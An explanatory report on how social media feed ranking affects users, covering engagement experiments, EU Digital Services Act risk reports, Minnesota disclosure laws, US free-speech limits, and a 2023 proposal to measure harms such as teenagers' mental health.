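The evidence is mixed on whether people use a platform less when its feed shows them fewer polarizing posts. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. According to ScienceBlog, the published version reports that people shown fewer polarizing posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, but reacted to a slightly higher share of the posts they saw.

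*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer experiment with similar results. The researchers used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, so the companies would have lost revenue.

An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, had more encouraging results. Researchers compared an engagement-based feed with one that reduced the influence of the most extreme users without removing anyone's posts. The engagement-based feed raised the share of emotional, political and moralising posts 37% above the site's normal level before an election and 80% above it afterwards, according to MediaCat's *Study*. Northwestern University (2026) reports that people with the alternative feed saw less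 toxic content, and that after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed.

These findings are compatible because people can enjoy a feed more and still spend less time on it. A company would reject the change if it judged it by time spent, but might keep it if it asked users how much they enjoyed the feed.

### How engagement can rise while users lose out

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan analysed this conflict mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, users have inconsistent preferences, so what they choose in the moment differs from what they actually want. The platform aims to make its users better off but can observe only their engagement.

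A much simplified version shows how the two can separate. Suppose a user opens an app that has ten posts she will be glad to have seen. Each takes a minute and is worth 2 points more to her than whatever else she would have done with that minute. Every later post is worth 1 point less than the alternative. On reflection she would stop after the tenth, but after each post there is a probability p that impulse carries her on to another. On average she watches p / (1 − p) posts too many, which gives:

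posts watched = good posts + p / (1 − p)

net value = 2 × good posts − p / (1 − p)

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Version of the app | Good posts | p | Posts watched | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.90 | 19 | +11 |
| Better selection | 15 | 0.90 | 24 | +21 |
| Autoplay added | 10 | 0.95 | 29 | +1 |
| Stronger autoplay | 10 | 0.96 | 34, if she stays | −4 |

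Both a better selection and autoplay raise engagement, but only the better selection makes her better off. A company that compared the number of posts watched would choose autoplay, because she watches 29 posts with it and 24 with the better selection. The company would then have good reason to try the stronger version, which makes the app no longer worth opening, so she deletes it. Kleinberg and his co-authors derive the same pattern in their full model, in which engagement climbs steadily until users quit "cold turkey".

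The opposing view is that engagement is the best available evidence of what people want. People have to spend time to watch a video, but they can tell a researcher that they would prefer more science and less gossip without giving anything up. Many people say they want a varied, civil feed and then skip the posts that would make it one. On this view, a platform that overrides its users' behaviour replaces their taste with its own.

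Some of the evidence supports this. Milli and colleagues' participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that X's ranking conflicted with its users' values, but that the posts people liked and reposted generally matched them. The average correlations were between 0.22 and 0.41, depending on the action and the user's party. For replies, the correlation was close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to argue.

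Engagement is therefore a reasonable guide to people's wishes for some actions and a poor one for others, and a platform that weights a reply ten times as heavily as a like gives more weight to the less reliable signal. The figures for replies need a larger study, though, because Epstein and colleagues recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If 6.8% of these were replies, the result is based on about 65 replies.

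The revealed-preference argument is also weaker for political posts, because participants in the study by Milli and colleagues wanted these posts less when the algorithm had chosen them. The argument also assumes that users are the best judges of whether to keep scrolling, which TikTok's own staff did not believe about minors.

### Teenagers, years of use and other people's feeds

The researchers who recruited volunteers on Facebook, Instagram and X studied only adults. They were worried about elections, so they measured mostly political outcomes, and their experiments provide little evidence about sleep, body image or compulsive use. Gauthier and colleagues did ask about life satisfaction and found no significant effect, but their participants were about 50 years old on average, and a ranking change could affect fourteen-year-olds quite differently.

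The longest of the experiments changed people's feeds for three months, but a teenager may use the same app for five years. Small effects might fade as people get used to a feed, or accumulate as the feed adapts to their reactions and they follow more of the accounts it suggests. A week-long experiment can't show which of these happens.

Like A/B tests, these designs miss most of what ranking does to people outside the test. Participants with a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through a ranked feed or had written to do well in one. Milli and colleagues note that their comparison may therefore understate the long-term effect of Twitter's algorithm on what people see. The algorithm could also have shaped the chronological timeline by suggesting whom to follow.

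Participants were also unusual, since only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation to the 2020 reshare experiment agreed to take part. The independent studies did not rely on the company, but they had practical limits. On one of the two recruitment sites that Piccardi and colleagues used, 4,293 people began the screening but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X, mainly because the rest were on phones or unsupported browsers. The extension works only on desktop computers, so outside researchers could not use it to change the feed in a phone app, where most teenagers would see it.

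## What the law makes platforms publish: European risk reports and American disclosure rules

Platforms can run experiments on phone apps, on teenagers and over several years that outside researchers cannot. Since 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest platforms to assess the harm their designs may do and to publish the assessments. Since July 2025 a Minnesota law has required platforms to publish the results of their product experiments. But the European reports contain very few measurements of how design affects users, and the industry is challenging Minnesota's law in court.

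### From assessment to publication

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once a year, each must assess four kinds of "systemic risk": illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to public debate and elections, and harm to public health and minors. Article 34 requires the platform to consider how its recommender system affects these risks. Article 35 then requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them, which can include changes to the recommender system or default settings.

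Every year, an independent auditor whom the platform hires and pays checks whether the platform has met its duties. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not. The platform must publish its risk assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report, but may remove confidential information first. The first assessments were due in August 2023 and became public in November 2024, so they described the products as they had been more than a year earlier.

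Platforms must also assess a new feature before releasing it if it is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. This rule has stopped at least one feature. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app rewarded people for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. The European Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and that August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

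The Commission could act on the missing assessment alone, without proving that the rewards had harmed anyone. But a rewards programme is new and easy to see. A company that gives replies more weight in its ranking can more easily decide that the change is not critical, because the law sets no numerical threshold for a critical impact.

### What the reports contain

Each risk report runs to more than 100 pages. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by ECNL, a civil society organisation in The Hague, reviews three rounds of these reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The companies listed their categories of risk but did not explain what level of risk they would accept or which benchmarks they had used. X, for example, sorts risks into three tiers by how serious they remain after its safety measures, but does not give the criteria for any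 tier.

TikTok's 2025 report repeats the same sentence on ten pages, calling the rate of proactive removals a "positive indicator of the efficacy of TikTok's content moderation systems and processes". One of those pages is in the section on online engagement risks, which covers digital well-being. On the same page, TikTok reports that over nine months it removed 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy after users had reported them.

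Readers can learn little from these figures about whether anyone is safer. A proactive removal rate is the share of removed posts that the company found before a user reported them, so it leaves out posts that nobody found. Facebook removed 6.8 million posts about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders in the first quarter of 2025, 98.9% of them proactively. The rate would have been the same if the company had missed another 6.8 million. Prevalence does account for missed posts, but neither measure covers harm from posts that break no rule.

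X's main figure has a similar fault. Users appealed about 2% of its "restricted reach" labels and won 1% of those appeals, which X took to mean that the labels were roughly 99% accurate. Out of a million labelled posts, that would be 20,000 appeals and 200 reversals. The other 980,000 labels may be right or wrong, since nobody appealed them.

Chapman and Steinberg show that TikTok's report describes some safeguards in its recommender system, such as spacing out videos about extreme dieting, so ECNL's claim that the platforms share no information about algorithms used for anything except moderation is slightly too strong. But TikTok's report includes no test comparing users who had the safeguard with users who did not. Chapman and Steinberg found that the platforms' reports focused mostly on content and on what users do, and gave no metrics showing whether the safeguards work. The European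 Partnership for Democracy (EPD) and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe reached a similar conclusion about elections, finding that the platforms still blamed outside actors for the risks and largely ignored their own structure.

The companies often had better figures than they published in their risk reports. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *New KGI Report Finds US Litigation Reveals Gaps* compares the 2025 reports of Snap and YouTube with records from American lawsuits, as Chapman and Steinberg had done for Meta and TikTok.

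| Question | Company's 2025 EU report | Internal records |
|---|---|---|
| How many teenagers does Snap's Family Center reach? | Cites the tool more than 40 times, without saying how many use it | 0.33% of teenage users enrolled |
| Do YouTube's break and bedtime reminders work? | Lists its safety tools, with scant detail on their effects | Staff wrote in 2025 that they "don't know" |
| How does time on TikTok vary by age? | Gives few details about who uses the app | 1.74 hours a day for under-15s, 1.24 hours for ages 18 to 24 |

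The enrolment figure alone would have changed how a reader judged Snap's report. If Family Center removed all risk for the teenagers enrolled, and they faced the same risks as other teenagers, the average risk would fall by only about a third of 1%.

The records show that Instagram, for instance, had found that notifications triggered 33% of teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. But the records mostly concern American users, some are undated, and the companies say they have not yet had a full chance to answer them.

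Meta and TikTok had relevant results but left them out. YouTube's staff had not looked closely at whether the reminders worked. Snap's head of user research testified that the company had never studied its users' experiences of mental health, addiction or anxiety. Snap therefore had no such research to publish, but it could still formally meet the DSA's duty to assess these risks by describing its tools.

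The audits have not supplied the missing evidence on whether safeguards work. YouTube's audit cites screen-time limits as a safeguard against behavioural addiction in children, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute found nothing in YouTube's assessment on whether the limits reduce it. Regulators have also deferred the question. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, has published a first overview of systemic risks. Later editions will include more on good practice as more data on effectiveness become available, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*.

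The reports have had one clear use, in enforcement. Because companies must file risk assessments, the Commission can fault them for poor ones, as it did in its addictive-design proceeding against TikTok.

### Data for outside researchers

The Board expects some of the missing evidence to come from researchers. Under Article 40 of the DSA, they apply to the platform itself for data that anyone can see, such as the views and likes on public posts, and to a national regulator for internal data. The regulator is usually Ireland's, because most of the large platforms have their European headquarters there. It checks that the researchers belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure, then orders the platform to provide the data.

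The second route opened on 29 October 2025, when a delegated act, a set of detailed rules supplementing the law, came into force. It lists A/B test results as an example of the data researchers may request. An academic could in principle obtain the sort of test result that, in TikTok's case, became public only through a badly redacted lawsuit. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a request, on the grounds that it does not hold the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, and it must suggest an alternative. Researchers can use this route only to study systemic risks in the EU, and they can't obtain results for tests the company never ran.

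So far the Commission has taken enforcement action over the first route, which is older and much less demanding. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok put researchers through burdensome procedures and often left them with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, partly because X obstructed access to public data. X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting the data themselves.

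Platforms had been closing their interfaces for years. Burnat and Davidson (2025), in *The Accountability Paradox*, compared the interfaces of four platforms up to the end of 2024. In 2021 a Twitter programme let academics collect 10 million posts a month. Twitter ended it in 2023, and researchers then had to use the ordinary paid tiers, where a million posts a month cost $5,000. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in August 2024 and left researchers with its more restricted Content Library.

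Burnat and Davidson link the restrictions to the platforms' growing use of AI because each restriction came within six months of a new AI feature. Their table has only eight such pairs, and platforms add AI features so often that some would fall that close to a restriction by chance, so the reason for the restrictions is less well documented than the restrictions themselves.

Even broad access to public posts would be of limited use for studying structural harm. It could show how many people liked a dieting video, but not that one girl received forty such videos in an evening. To find that out, researchers need records of what each person saw, which they can get only through the newer route or from volunteers who install tracking software.

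### A Dutch order about one setting

Article 38 of the DSA is much more specific. It requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. Facebook and Instagram offered such feeds, but the apps returned people to the profiled feed when they went to another section or reopened the app.

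Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta. On 2 October 2025, four weeks before a national election, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the choice direct and easy for Dutch users, and to keep it in place until they changed it. The court considered a choice that kept lapsing a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that manipulates people or gets in the way of their decisions. It gave Meta two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal, and argued that the Commission and the regulators, rather than national courts, should deal with such questions.

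Bits of Freedom did not have to show that profiled feeds harm anyone or measure the harm. A user can check whether Meta has complied by choosing the non-profiled feed, closing the app and reopening it to see whether the choice was kept.

But a rule that is easy to check may still do little for users. Like TikTok's optional screen-time tools, the setting helps only people who look for it, and even they may keep following accounts that the algorithm suggested. The maximum penalty of €5 million was also small for Meta, whose 2024 revenue of about $164 billion works out to more than that every twenty minutes.

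### Minnesota's list of figures

The Minnesota Legislature's *325M.33 Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) takes another approach, and specifies many of the figures to publish. Each platform must explain how it judges the quality of posts and users' stated preferences, and how it weights these against other ranking signals. It must also publish:

- how much time people spend on the platform, and how often they post, comment, share and message, at eight points from the 10th percentile to the 99.9th
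- how many notifications people receive in a day, and in each hour from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., at the same percentiles
- a description of every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, with certain results

The percentiles are much more informative than an average. If the median user spends 40 minutes a day on an app and the 99th percentile is six hours, one user in a hundred spends at least six hours a day on it, and the public can follow that figure from year to year. But the percentiles cover all account holders together, so the published figures might not change if teenagers received more notifications at night while adults received fewer.

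The rule on experiments requires a platform to report how each experiment affected users' viewing of or engagement with posts they considered high or low in quality, posts that matched or went against their stated preferences, and posts that broke the platform's rules. It does not require the platform to report effects on sleep, mood or time spent. If the law had been in force, TikTok would have had to describe its test of the 60-minute prompt, but it could have left out the most important result, the effect on average use.

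The original bill, introduced in 2024 as the *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act*, would have restricted platforms from optimising for engagement against their users' stated preferences. The enacted section requires platforms to explain their ranking but does not restrict it.

The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* (2025). The day before, NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, had asked a federal court to block it. More than a year later, NetChoice (2025) still listed its complaint as the latest step in the case.

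The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* keeps the state's disclosure rules and adds a ban on "addictive interface features" on the accounts of children aged 15 and under. These features include infinite scroll, autoplay, most push notifications, visible counts of reactions to the child's posts, and feeds selected using the child's personal information. Parents can sue, and a family that proves a reckless or knowing violation receives at least $10,000. Like the Dutch order, this law specifies features that anyone can check for, so a court could enforce it without a measure of harm. However, the law gives the state no way to find out whether the ban helps.

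### What American states can compel

The US First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Since *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about advertising, courts have generally allowed the government to require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product, if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. Other compelled speech usually has to pass strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen a narrow way to pursue it.

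In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the stricter test to a California social media law. The law required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and on how they dealt with such posts. A lower court had treated these reports as factual disclosure, but the Ninth Circuit reasoned that a company takes a position on a contested political question when it has to say what counts as hate speech or disinformation. The court held that this part of the law probably failed strict scrutiny, and California agreed in a February 2025 settlement not to enforce it.

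The ruling leaves some room for laws that require platforms to publish figures. The judges suggested that California might have asked whether a company moderates a certain category of post, without making it define the category. By that reasoning, Minnesota's requirement to publish percentiles for time spent and notifications at night should be the easiest part of its law to defend, because the figures contain no opinion. The requirement to explain how a platform assesses "quality" is much closer to what the Ninth Circuit rejected. Minnesota is in a different circuit, so its courts may follow the ruling but do not have to.

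Measures of harm are harder to classify. The number of teenagers using an app at 2 a.m. is a fact, but the claim that the app damages their sleep is a scientific conclusion, which a company may dispute. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required platforms to tell minors about the health effects of social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). A state would probably have a stronger legal case if it required platforms to publish raw test results and left the interpretation to others. Even that is uncertain, since one question in the case covered by EPIC's *NetChoice v. Bonta (CA Addictive Feeds Law)* is whether California may require a platform to publish how many minors use it.

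NetChoice also argues that ranking is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of stories, and that compelled disclosure therefore puts pressure on protected speech. The courts have not settled this. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*, the Ninth Circuit noted in the same California case that the Supreme Court had left open which algorithmic feeds count as expression.

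A company can also agree to be measured, which largely avoids the constitutional problem. Meta did so in its August 2026 settlement with the states, which still needed a court's approval when it was announced. An independent auditor and the states will regularly assess whether Meta has introduced the new features for teenagers and whether they work, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announcement, *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). The announcement does not specify what result would count as failure.

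### Secrecy, privacy and cost

NetChoice calls the platforms' algorithms their "most valuable, closely guarded tools" and says Minnesota would force companies to give them away to competitors. European officials have accepted a similar argument. In November 2023 the Commission refused a request for one platform's risk report to protect the company's commercial interests, according to the European Ombudsman. The following month the Commission opened an investigation into the same company, partly because it suspected that the platform's risk assessment was inadequate.

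The argument is weaker for ranking weights because X has already published its own, and a competitor that copied a platform's weights would still lack the trained model. NetChoice's lawyer Paul Taske also warned that bad actors could exploit published algorithms. The one-word comments on Facebook showed that this worry is reasonable, but it applies much less to results, because knowing that a feature reduced teenagers' sleep by ten minutes doesn't help anyone get a post more views.

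Privacy is a serious objection to releasing individual records, particularly those of minors. Burnat and Davidson recommend secure enclaves, which are computing environments where researchers can analyse data but not take it away. They also recommend differential privacy, which adds small random errors to results so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. Percentiles and averages over thousands of users carry far less risk.

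NetChoice's complaint about worldwide data has some basis in the law's text. Minnesota Legislature's *325M.31 Definitions* defines an account holder as anyone with an account, wherever they live, so a platform would apparently have to calculate its percentiles for the whole world. A large company could easily produce most of these figures. Publishing every experiment on 1,000 or more users would take more work, because the requirement would cover almost every A/B test on a large platform, and few readers could find the important results among thousands of routine ones.

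Another Minnesota bill, HF 3980, would require platforms to keep at least one long-term holdout group, test all their design changes against it and publish the comparison every year, according to track.mn, which summarises state legislation. This would be more practical because readers would have one set of results to examine instead of thousands.

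## The 2023 proposal for "accountability infrastructure"

In June 2023, Lubin and Gilbert proposed adding measures of harm to the randomised tests that platforms already run, and making companies act on the results. Their proposal offered a way to settle which harms a platform should measure and what should happen if the result is bad. Publishing a yearly comparison with a holdout group, as the Minnesota bill HF 3980 would require, does not settle either question.

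According to the 2023 proposal, few restraints reach product design, and few public assessments show where the problems are or how serious they are. Companies make decisions about the product, the algorithm and the interface in sequence, and each decision changes the user behaviour that the next one builds on. The proposal gives TikTok as an example. Its algorithm is probably not much more advanced than Facebook's or Twitter's, and its pull probably comes from how closely the algorithm and the interface fit together. If so, testing either one alone could miss most of the effect.

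Giving researchers more data would not fix this by itself. *How to Assess Platform Impact on Mental Health and Civic Norms* (2023) compares doing so to showing them the outcomes of a drug trial without telling them who took the drug and who took the placebo. Researchers also need to know which version of the product each user got, and someone must have asked those users about their health.

The 2023 proposal defines "accountability infrastructure" as a system that can assess and reduce harms to groups at risk. Under it, companies could pursue profit as they liked until a population's health measurably suffered.

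### Cholera, sewers and feeds

The proposal borrows its model from the nineteenth-century fight against epidemics. In 1854 the physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump on Broad Street. He did not know what organism caused the disease, but he could show that people who drank the water fell ill, and that was enough to act on. Many reformers still believed that bad smells spread disease. London commissioned new sewers when the stench of the Thames became unbearable in 1858, and they nonetheless protected people from cholera by carrying waste away from the water supply.

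In the analogy to John Snow's cholera investigation, posts are the water, apps are the pumps, and feedback loops are the risk of infection. Lubin and Gilbert conclude that a society can limit a harm before scientists fully understand its mechanism, as long as it can observe the harm and change what spreads it. Platforms have an advantage Snow lacked, because they can quickly change the feed for a random half of their users.

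The analogy is much weaker for outcomes. Victorian reformers agreed that they wanted to prevent mass deaths, and they could count those deaths in official records. *Accountability Infrastructure for Recommender Systems*, a 2022 conference poster by the same authors, acknowledged that public health had a clear definition of the problem and structured data, while platforms are larger and more opaque. A teenager's low mood may have many causes, whereas cholera kills within days and leaves little doubt about the cause. A feed that makes one teenager miserable may also help another find friends, but nobody wanted contaminated water.

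It is also hard to study something that almost everybody uses. The U.S. National Academies' report *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) gives the example of a population in which everyone smokes, where smoking would explain little about who gets lung cancer. Comparing teenagers who use social media with the few who don't has the same weakness. A/B tests partly avoid it because they compare two versions of a product among people who all use it.

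### Effects, agreement and a data system

Lubin and Gilbert set three preconditions for a limit on design. A product change must have consistent, observable effects on a defined metric. People must agree, at least provisionally, that the metric captures a specific harm. Finally, a system must exist to collect and assess the data, with proper oversight and protection for users' privacy.

The experiments on live feeds give the proposal some support on observable effects. Some effects on feelings were small, but platforms have samples large enough to detect them. The 2023 paper adds some evidence from advertising trials that one of its authors ran during the pandemic. Videos in which nurses described their emergency rooms persuaded people to take public-health advice seriously, but they also lowered measures of social trust, perhaps because the nurses described people who had broken the rules.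 The team later found messages that persuaded people without lowering trust. The trials measured reactions to single videos in an artificial setting, and the authors expected the effects to fade. Still, a team that measured only persuasion would have chosen the nurses' videos without noticing the loss of trust.

To secure agreement, the authors would start with two subjects they consider apolitical: mental health, especially among teenagers, and trust between people. They hope a system built for these could later address more divisive harms.

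Large platforms already have most of what the data system needs, including user surveys, random assignment and holdout groups. People outside the companies have much less access to these tools. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes the experiments that platforms have run with academics as rare, ad hoc and highly selective.

### What makes a metric usable

The paper also asks that each metric be actionable, critical and comparable. The examples in this table are illustrations, not the authors' own.

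| Quality | What it requires | A measure that passes | A measure that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Results arrive in time to change a product decision | Share of 13-to-15-year-olds using the app after midnight, in each test of notifications | The yearly national rate of teenage depression, which nobody can trace to one change in one app |
| Critical | A specific outcome, for a defined group, that society has a compelling reason to protect | Depression scores among girls aged 11 to 13 | Complaints from users in general about too many advertisements |
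| Comparable | Simple and standard enough to compare features and products | The same two questions, in the same words, on every app | Prevalence, because each company counts views that break its own rules |

A single measure with all three qualities is hard to find. Depression is critical, but it may take months to develop, so a short test will probably miss it. Late-night use responds to a change in notifications within days, but it measures health only indirectly, since a teenager who chats until one on a Saturday morning may simply sleep until ten.

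### The candidate measures

One of the paper's suggestions for mental health is the Patient Health Questionnaire-2 (PHQ-2), a two-question screening test for depression. It asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had little interest or pleasure in doing things, and how often they have felt down, depressed or hopeless. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and a total of 3 or more usually calls for a fuller assessment. The questions would fit easily into a feed, and researchers have tested them extensively. But at the end of a one-week product test, half of the two weeks they ask about would fall before the change. Similar short questionnaires exist for anxiety, stress and eating disorders.

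The general trust question is whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful in dealing with people. The Pew Research Center and many academics have used it for years and found it stable. That makes it useful for comparing years, but probably less useful for judging one quarter's product changes. Lower trust also may not always be a harm. If a ranking change shows more people accurate reports of a fraud, their trust may fall for good reason, and a rule that blocked the change would mostly help the fraudster.

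The Photographic Affect Meter asks people to choose which of 25 pictures best matches how they feel. This takes a few seconds, so an app could easily include it at the end of a session. A single choice reveals little, but averages over many people can be informative once researchers have validated them. However, the meter records passing mood, so a good documentary about a famine would score badly.

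Lubin and Gilbert also suggest that volunteers could share sleep and heart-rate data from phones and fitness devices. Sleep looks like the more promising measure for teenagers, because a device can record it without asking them to judge their own state of mind, and few people would dispute that losing sleep is bad for them.

Two years later, Lubin and a larger team changed the plan in *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They accept that typical health measures may not be sensitive to short-term changes in design. They propose that companies' own tests track intermediate signs of harm, such as bad experiences, body dissatisfaction, compulsive use and lost sleep. Outside researchers would separately survey users over six months or more and include questions about depression and well-being. The company and outside surveys would share some questions so that researchers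 could check the companies' results against their own.

The revised plan is a substantial improvement. The 2023 paper expected most products to pass their assessments easily, but a depression score hardly changes in a three-week test, so even harmful products would pass. The revised plan relies instead on a link between bad experiences this month and poor health next year. The team cites research that supports such a link, and the long outside surveys would show whether it holds for particular platforms.

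### Who would have to measure, and how

The duties in the 2023 proposal grow with the number of people who use a product each month.

| Monthly users | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Submit a plan for measuring possible structural harms |
| 10 million | Collect data on them consistently |
| 50 million | Carry out enforceable quarterly assessments of the whole product, with separate results for key groups |
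| 100 million | Carry out enforceable monthly assessments, and also assess specific releases in any part of the product with at least 50 million users |

These tiers would spare small companies most of the cost. But they are based on total users rather than users at risk, so an app with nine million users, all of them teenagers, would only have to submit a plan. The proposal also applies outside social media, to Netflix's recommendations and to search engines with generative AI.

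Lubin and Gilbert divide the administration into nine steps:

1. Choose which structural harms to address first.
2. Define the metrics, the groups to examine and the size of effect that triggers intervention.
3. Set the number of users at which the rules begin to apply.
4. Build the measurement tools, such as surveys.
5. Appoint evaluators who are independent of the product's developers.
6. Set rules for transparency and reporting.
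7. Track whether the company does enough to reduce any harm.
8. Escalate if it does not, or if its remedy fails.
9. Revise the system, including the metrics, the triggers and the list of harms.

The proposal gives no figure for the trigger in step 2. Companies and regulators would probably argue about that figure more than anything else on the list.

The evaluators would come from universities or non-profit organisations and have no financial interest in the result. Raw data would stay on the company's systems, and only people working on a particular evaluation could see it. The evaluators would publish results for whole groups, after the kind of review that a health trial gets. They would apply differential privacy to anything more detailed that they had to release.

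Keeping the data inside the company protects privacy, but it also means the researchers must rely on the company's account of who saw which version. Lubin and colleagues therefore propose giving them the right to audit user-level records on the company's systems.

Consent is a harder problem. Under the 2023 plan, the company would tell users that they were contributing to evaluations but not what each one was about. That resembles the general consent behind Facebook's 2012 experiment on emotional posts, and asking thirteen-year-olds about depression would be at least as sensitive. The 2025 team acknowledges that university ethics rules may be stricter than the platforms' usual practice but does not resolve the issue.

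### Does mental health command agreement?

Almost everyone agrees that teenagers' mental health matters, but scientists disagree sharply about whether feeds affect it and how to measure the effect. A limit on feeds needs some agreement on those questions too. The 2023 paper is inconsistent about the evidence. It says in one passage that research has "convincingly demonstrated" systemic effects on mental health and trust, and in another that the existence of discrete harms "remains highly contested". It cites the same review for both statements, an ongoing collection of studies by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge.

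The National Academies committee, whose report came out in December 2023, did not find enough evidence to conclude that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Most of the studies it reviewed measured people at a single point in time, so they could not separate cause from effect. Following people over time helps but does not fully solve the problem. The report describes a teenager who turns to social media on learning that their parents are divorcing and becomes depressed months later. The social media use came before the depression, but the divorce may have caused both.

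The committee still named unhealthy comparisons with others and lost sleep as potential harms of social media. It suggested that average effects might be small because good and bad experiences cancel out. For example, LGBTQ+ teenagers who used social media had fewer symptoms of depression but a higher risk of being bullied.

Twenge had presented her findings to the committee. She told the Los Angeles Times (2023) that, as far as she knew, the committee had ignored them. She argued that parents would care that heavy users are twice as likely to be depressed.

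The same data can show a small association and a doubled risk. Suppose a quarter of girls are heavy users, and 20% of them are depressed, twice the 10% rate among other girls. The correlation between heavy use and depression is then only 0.13, and heavy use accounts for less than 2% of the variation in who is depressed. It is fair for critics to call the association small and for Twenge to call it alarming, but neither figure shows what causes it.

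Haidt and Rausch (2026) make the fullest recent case for harm in *Social media is harming adolescents*. They separate whether social media is safe for teenagers today from whether it caused the rise in mental illness that began in the 2010s. For the first question, they ask readers to apply the civil trial standard, under which harm need only be more likely than not. They consider wrongly declaring social media safe much worse than needlessly making children wait a few years for an account. Someone who gives more weight to the support that isolated teenagers find online would see less difference between the two mistakes.

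Their best evidence on cause comes from trials in which people cut down on social media. One review of 32 such trials, with 5,544 participants, found that depression improved by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. The psychologist Chris Ferguson had earlier pooled 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. According to Haidt and Rausch, a reanalysis of his data found that people felt worse in trials shorter than a week and better in longer ones. They attribute the early dip to something like withdrawal.

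Those effects are several times larger than the ones in the deactivation experiment that Meta helped to run. The 32 trials averaged about 170 participants each, and researchers are less likely to publish small trials with disappointing results, so the larger deactivation experiment is probably closer to the truth for adults. But it had no participants under 18, and the trial that Haidt and Rausch single out as especially important recruited distressed people aged 17 to 25, so neither is a good guide to the effects on thirteen-year-olds.

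Haidt and Rausch also cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened after high-speed internet arrived, particularly among young people and women. The studies cover whole populations, which short trials cannot, but fast internet brought many things besides social media.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist and one of Haidt's best-known critics, argued in a *Nature* review that studies following people over time instead suggest that young people who already have mental-health problems use social media more, or in different ways. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not support this. Odgers (2026), in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, still argues that the panic over teenagers' use of social media departs from the science. Grimes and Ohakpougwu (2026), in *Panic First, Evidence Later*, openly side with the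 critics and collect arguments from six of them, including that the effects are negligibly small, that they vary from person to person, and that data from other countries do not fit Haidt's account.

A newer study in *Pediatrics*, described by Dolan (2026) in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, suggests that each side is partly right. It followed more than 11,000 American adolescents for five years. In mid-adolescence, compulsive use and symptoms of depression appeared to reinforce each other, especially among girls. The study found no similar cycle for anxiety, although anxiety had improved more than depression in the trials where people cut down on social media. A regulator choosing between a depression questionnaire and an anxiety questionnaire would therefore find support for the first in this study and for the second in the trials.

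### What the dispute means for the choice of metric

The dispute is partly about which outcomes to combine. An influential review of 226 studies found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and a broad index of well-being. The correlation was 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety, which Haidt and Rausch take as evidence that the index hides the harm. Step 2 of the 2023 proposal also calls for an index of metrics. A regulator who combined depression with social connection might get a reassuring figure while depression got worse. Giving each outcome its own limit would be safer.

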